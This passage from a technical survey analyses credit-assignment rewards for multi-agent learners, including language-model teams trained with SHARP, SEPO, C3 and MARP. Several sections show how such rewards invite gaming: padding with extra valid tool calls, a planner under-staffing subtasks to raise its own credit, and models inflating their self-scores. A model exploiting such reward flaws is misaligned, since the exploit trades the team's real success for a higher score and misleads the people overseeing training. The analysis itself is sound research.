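Agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B, so they reach AB, one of the two best joint actions. But the values are not factored for G. If agent 2 goes to A, moving agent 1 to B would raise G by 3, yet Q_1 still ranks A above B. This does no harm while agent 2 stays at B, but it matters if agent 2 explores or breaks down.

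The converse does hold. Suppose each Q_i depends only on the agent's own action and satisfies the sign condition for G. If the agents start from any joint action and each in turn switches to the action that maximises its Q_i, no switch lowers G. They reach the same final joint action from every starting point, so that joint action maximises G.

If the mixing function is strictly increasing in every agent's value, the agents' values are factored for Q_tot, because with the others' actions fixed, Q_tot rises exactly when Q_i does. But such a Q_tot cannot represent the two-site example. Q_1 would have to rank B higher when agent 2 is at A and A higher when agent 2 is at B, which is impossible if Q_1 depends only on agent 1's own action. The same conflict rules out a factored reward based on the agent's own action alone. QMIX also allows the mixing function to stay constant as an agent's value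 rises, but this doesn't remove the conflict, because both differences in G are strict. If agent 1 can see agent 2's site before choosing, Q_1 can depend on that site and the conflict disappears.

What the program learns depends on its data. The model in the table is wrong only about BA, which rarely occurs if the agents usually choose AB and seldom explore at the same time. If all four joint actions are equally common, the best-fitting model with a mixing function that never decreases predicts 14 for AA, AB and BA, and 6 for BB. Each agent must then value A above B, so both go to A and G is 12. The additive model also sends both agents to A on these data. This is the same outcome as under the equal split, although the program was meant to raise G.

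An additive model does even worse on an XOR game, where the team succeeds only if two agents make different choices. With equal data for each combination of choices, each agent's options all succeed half the time, so the best fit predicts 1/2 everywhere and the agents learn nothing. Deshmukh and colleagues use an XOR game to test the version of COSAC's model that includes scores for pairs.

Later methods made the team model more flexible. Weighted QMIX (2020) changed how much each joint action counts in the fit, while QTRAN (2019) and QPLEX (2021) dropped the monotonic mixing but kept individual-global-max. Even a perfect Q_tot would not make the separate Q_i factored, because individual-global-max requires them to agree with it only on the best joint action.

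### Fair shares of the credit

Some methods credit each agent with its Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders of arrival. If v(S) is what a group S would have produced without the others, agent i's share is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups that do not include agent i. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which proposes the formula for uses such as pricing the work of agents from different providers, lists the four properties that single it out. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything gets nothing. When two tasks are combined, an agent's share is the sum of its shares in each.

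None of these properties constrains how an agent's reward changes when the agent changes its action. At AA, the first agent to arrive adds 10 and the next adds 2, so each agent's Shapley value is 6. At AB, the agent at A adds 10 and the agent at B adds 5, in either order. At BB, each agent's value is 3. These values are the same as the rewards under the equal split, so both agents go to A, which shows that a fair share need not be factored.

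The main argument for Shapley credit over difference rewards is that it still rewards duplicated work. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) compares the two when one language model makes several attempts at the same problem. If two attempts find the same solution, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero. Shapley credit divides the solution's value between them.

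This looks fairer, but it can discourage useful changes. Suppose two agents have found the same solution, worth 1, and agent 2 could switch to another worth 0.4. The switch would raise G from 1 to 1.4 and agent 2's difference reward from 0 to 0.4, but lower its Shapley share from 0.5 to 0.4. Shapley credit has an advantage if the agents change at the same time. With difference rewards, neither agent loses anything by abandoning the shared solution alone, but the team loses that solution if both do.

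Shapley values are also hard to estimate. In 2020, Wang and colleagues built them into SQDDPG, a multi-agent learning algorithm. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the instability of such algorithms to the need to learn values for many groups of agents.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of assigning credit in a language-model team that ranks possible answers. Shapley-style credit put the right answer first in 35% of cases and in the top ten in 75%. It lowered accuracy at the top of the list, but not over the top ten. The paper's explanation is that averaging over many groups dilutes the credit for a decisive step, while routine behaviour, such as combining the other agents' comments, earns steady credit. Sampling only a few agent orderings also makes the estimates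 noisy.

### SHARP's mixed reward

SHARP, a method described in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner and several workers to answer questions using tools such as web search. They all run on the same language model with different instructions. If G is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, worker m's reward is

0.9 G + 0.9 (G − G_−m) + 0.1 T_m

G_−m is the outcome after the program masks worker m's contribution, and T_m is the average validity score of that worker's tool calls. The middle term is a difference reward, although the name SHARP refers to Shapley. It uses one comparison per worker instead of an average over orderings of the workers.

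Without the tool score, the reward is 1.8G − 0.9G_−m, which is factored if the worker cannot influence G_−m. But SHARP preserves the other agents' interactions when it masks a worker, so the worker may still influence G_−m. If the planner has already copied worker 1's finding into worker 2's instructions, the finding may remain there when worker 1 is masked, and worker 1 then gets no marginal credit for it. Because part of the reward is shared, a correct answer still gives at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the masked outcome. However, one correct answer may give 0.9 and another 1.8, although G is the same.

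The tool score breaks the sign condition even if the masking is perfect, because two actions with the same G can have different tool scores. It can also outweigh small differences in the chance of success. If scores run from 0 to 1, an option with perfect tool calls and a 50% chance of success gives an average of 1.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1, before subtracting the masked term. An option with invalid calls and a 55% chance gives 0.99. The paper's pseudocode adds up the tool scores instead of averaging them, so if each valid call scores 1, eighteen extra valid calls add as much reward as a correct answer.

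The planner's reward replaces the marginal credit with λ times the average of the workers' positive credits. The planner chooses the subtasks, so it can affect this average without improving the answer. Suppose a question depends on one fact, each worker has an independent 60% chance of finding it, and the planner can recognise the fact but cannot answer without it. With λ = 1 and no tool scores, the planner's rewards are as follows.

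| Workers sent | Chance of success | Average worker credit | Planner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Two | 84% | 0.24 | 0.97 |

With two workers, masking one changes the outcome only if the other failed to find the fact. For any λ above two thirds, the planner therefore gets more reward by sending one worker, although a second would raise the chance of success by 24 percentage points.

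SHARP improved results despite these incentives. Its average score on four benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best baseline, which gives all agents the shared reward. The reported gain of 14.05% over multi-agent systems is relative to the average of four baselines, one of them untrained. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, accuracy was 47% without marginal credit, 47.6% with credit only for the planner, 48% with credit only for the workers, and 50.76% with both. The gain from using both is seven or eight of the test's 200 questions.

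Calculating the credit roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, though the trained system used fewer tokens per question. Even after training, masking a worker changed nothing in about 83% of calls, so those calls got a marginal credit of zero.

Marginal credit also depends on how the designer measures G. In an example from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, a team had to name the party that held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that formal parties did not exist then, and the team answered accordingly. When the worker was masked, the team answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful. Its report was historically correct but lowered the measured G.

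### Instructions, self-assessment and reruns

Other methods for language-model teams also combine the shared outcome with a signal that is easier to observe. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a team to analyse satellite and map data about disasters. Each agent's reward combines the team's success with a score for how well the agent follows its instructions at every step, minus a penalty for long or repetitive runs. They added the penalty because an agent can follow its instructions while making valid but uninformative tool calls. The instruction score adds up over steps, so an unnecessary step still raises the reward if its score exceeds the added penalty. Accuracy rose from 82.43% before reinforcement learning to 90.11% after it, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction score.

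Li and colleagues tested SEPO alongside their difference reward. In SEPO, the two language models score themselves and each other, and these scores slightly adjust a shared reward of +1 or −1. The adjustment cannot make a wrong answer worth more than a right one, but it can change a model's reward when the answer stays the same. A higher self-score raises the model's reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. A model therefore has an incentive to rate itself highly whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, even if it contributed nothing. With OLMo 3 7B as the base model, SEPO and the plain shared reward both reached 87% on MATH500, while the difference reward reached 84.4%.

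In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use C3's replays to train text-based teams. At each decision, C3 samples several alternative messages, lets the later agents finish the task after each one, and compares each message's average result with the average for the other messages. The later agents can react differently to each message, whereas masking can leave their old reactions in the record.

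The comparison term does not depend on the message under evaluation, so on average C3 ranks messages by expected G, given how the later agents currently behave. A good plan therefore gets no credit if the next agent ignores it. Chen and colleagues also prove that deleting an agent and letting the rest react shifts the credit for all its messages at that point by the same amount, which preserves their order.

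The guarantee holds only if the written record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Random parts can be drawn again, but the guarantee no longer applies if a tool has changed an outside database that the program cannot restore.

Reruns also leave sampling noise. With n alternatives and B reruns at one decision, the error in a message's credit has a variance of

σ² n² / (B(n − 1))

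where σ² is the variance of the result after a given message. If success is a coin toss, σ² is 1/4. Four alternatives with four reruns each then give an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29, which is large if the alternatives differ in their chance of success by only 10 percentage points. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but a longer chain has more decisions to evaluate. Eight reruns spread over five decisions are not enough to compare two alternatives at each.

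In a two-agent team, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns per message. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest correlation that could be expected. A critic like COMA's reached 0.29 after training on the same data. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on MATH500 was 8.28 percentage points higher after training with C3 than with the stronger baseline.

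### Tracking who can affect whom

Reruns are rarely possible in a physical system, but the designer may know which agents can affect each other. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, study tasks where G is the sum of local rewards, one per agent. Their dependence graph shows whose actions can change whose next state. From it they calculate T_ji, the number of steps before agent j's action can first reach agent i. Agent j then learns from

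Σ_i Σ_{k ≥ T_ji} γ^k r_{i,k}

where r_{i,k} is agent i's local reward k steps later and γ is the discount. Agent j could not have affected any of the rewards left out of this sum. They form a context term, so removing them keeps the signal factored for the discounted G. Le and Ta prove that the policy gradient stays the same.

In the earlier repair example, agent 1 would get 5 for repairing the machine, because its action affects what agent 2 produces on day 2. It would get 1 + 2 = 3 for running the machine instead, so it would choose the repair. In the system of a hundred pairs, each agent would learn only from its own pair's output. But if every agent can immediately affect every other, each agent gets the whole team reward.

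For 200 agents that interact only in pairs, Le and Ta's bound on the number of samples needed is about a hundred times smaller than the bound for the team reward. With a fully connected graph, the two bounds are the same.

If the designer doesn't know the graph, a program has to estimate it. Le and Ta train one model to predict agent j's action from j's own state, and another to predict it from agent i's state before and after the action as well. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty about the action by more than about a tenth, the program adds a link from j to i. Like the correlation test for guessing effect sets, this test can miss joint influences. Le and Ta also bound the error in the gradient, but the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so it is of little use unless the graph is almost exactly right.

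Le and Ta tested learned graphs on a foraging game where agents sometimes have to collect food together. With independent learners, the typical score was 0.66 with local rewards, 0.68 with global rewards and 0.89 with the learned graph. With learners that shared a critic, the scores were 0.58, 0.77 and 0.85. The learned graph didn't improve results on SMAClite, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles. Le and Ta point out that their method assumes an agent can tell from its own state which other agents can affect it, which often isn't true.

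### Learning extra rewards

Another approach, called reward shaping, keeps the shared reward and adds guidance at each step. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that does not change which policies are best. It adds γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) at step t, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions cancel except for the first and last terms. If Φ is zero at the end, the total is G − Φ(s_0). Because no agent can change the starting state s_0, the shaped reward is still factored over the episode.

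In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each agent a small network that learns an extra reward from the agent's own observations and actions. The network can output any number at any step, so the extra rewards need not cancel out. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. After 5,000 episodes, the average reward was −24.20 for agents with the learned shaping, −23.19 for independent learners without it, and 1.92 for MAPPO, which trains the agents with a shared critic. Each figure is an average over three runs.

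The comparison with the independent learners suggests that this shaping network did not help. The 26-point gap to MAPPO is weaker evidence about rewards, because MAPPO's critic sees the whole state during training. The scores are also hard to interpret. The environment's reward cannot exceed zero, because distances and collisions only lower it, so MAPPO's score of 1.92 must include the hand-written bonuses for approaching and covering landmarks. Yet MAPPO covered only 0.27 landmarks on average, while the other two methods covered 0.89 and 0.96.

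Akella's proof sketch does not support the title's claim of a fundamental limit, because it considers only rewards that depend on an agent's own state and action. Such rewards cannot reflect how agents affect one another, but agents that learn separately can use rewards that respond to others, such as the attendance-based difference reward in the bar problem.

### Rewards from judgements of whole episodes

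*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes MARP, a method that, like IMAP, learns rewards by comparing finished episodes. MARP trains one reward model for all agents. The model scores an agent's action based on that agent's observation, and each agent tries to raise only the sum of its own scores.

In the Joint-Episode version, the program adds up the scores of all agents in an episode and adjusts the model until better episodes have higher totals. Even a model that fits perfectly can give the agents rewards that are not factored. Suppose agents in the two-site example can see whether they share a site, and the model's scores are the rewards of the equal split. These scores add up to G for every joint action, so the model ranks every pair of episodes correctly, but both agents go to A.

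The Local-Trajectory version compares one agent's record at a time and labels it with the rank of the whole episode. G is 15 when the agents are alone at separate sites, 12 when they share A, and 6 when they share B. A model that learns this order gives both agents the right incentives. With a hundred pairs, however, an episode's rank depends mostly on the other ninety-nine pairs, so the labels are about as noisy as the team reward.

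Caftory and colleagues tested both versions of MARP in Harvest, a game where agents pick apples that regrow at a rate that depends on how many other apples are nearby. Agents that received a reward of 1 for each apple they ate stripped the orchard and did not recover. With either version of MARP, agents learned to leave enough apples for more to grow, and neither version was consistently better. The Joint-Episode model learned to give a lower score for eating an isolated apple, so it avoided the problem in the two-site example.

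The baseline in Harvest was a selfish reward, so the experiment does not show whether MARP improves on a team or difference reward. A formula ranked the episodes, so the rankings had none of the inconsistencies of human judges. Caftory and colleagues do not claim that their model recovers a correct or unique division of credit, and they note that the agents in Harvest were alike and tended to learn similar behaviour. When episodes were ranked by efficiency alone, the Local-Trajectory agents shared the apples less and less equally. Retraining the reward model on efficiency multiplied by equality kept the shares much more even.
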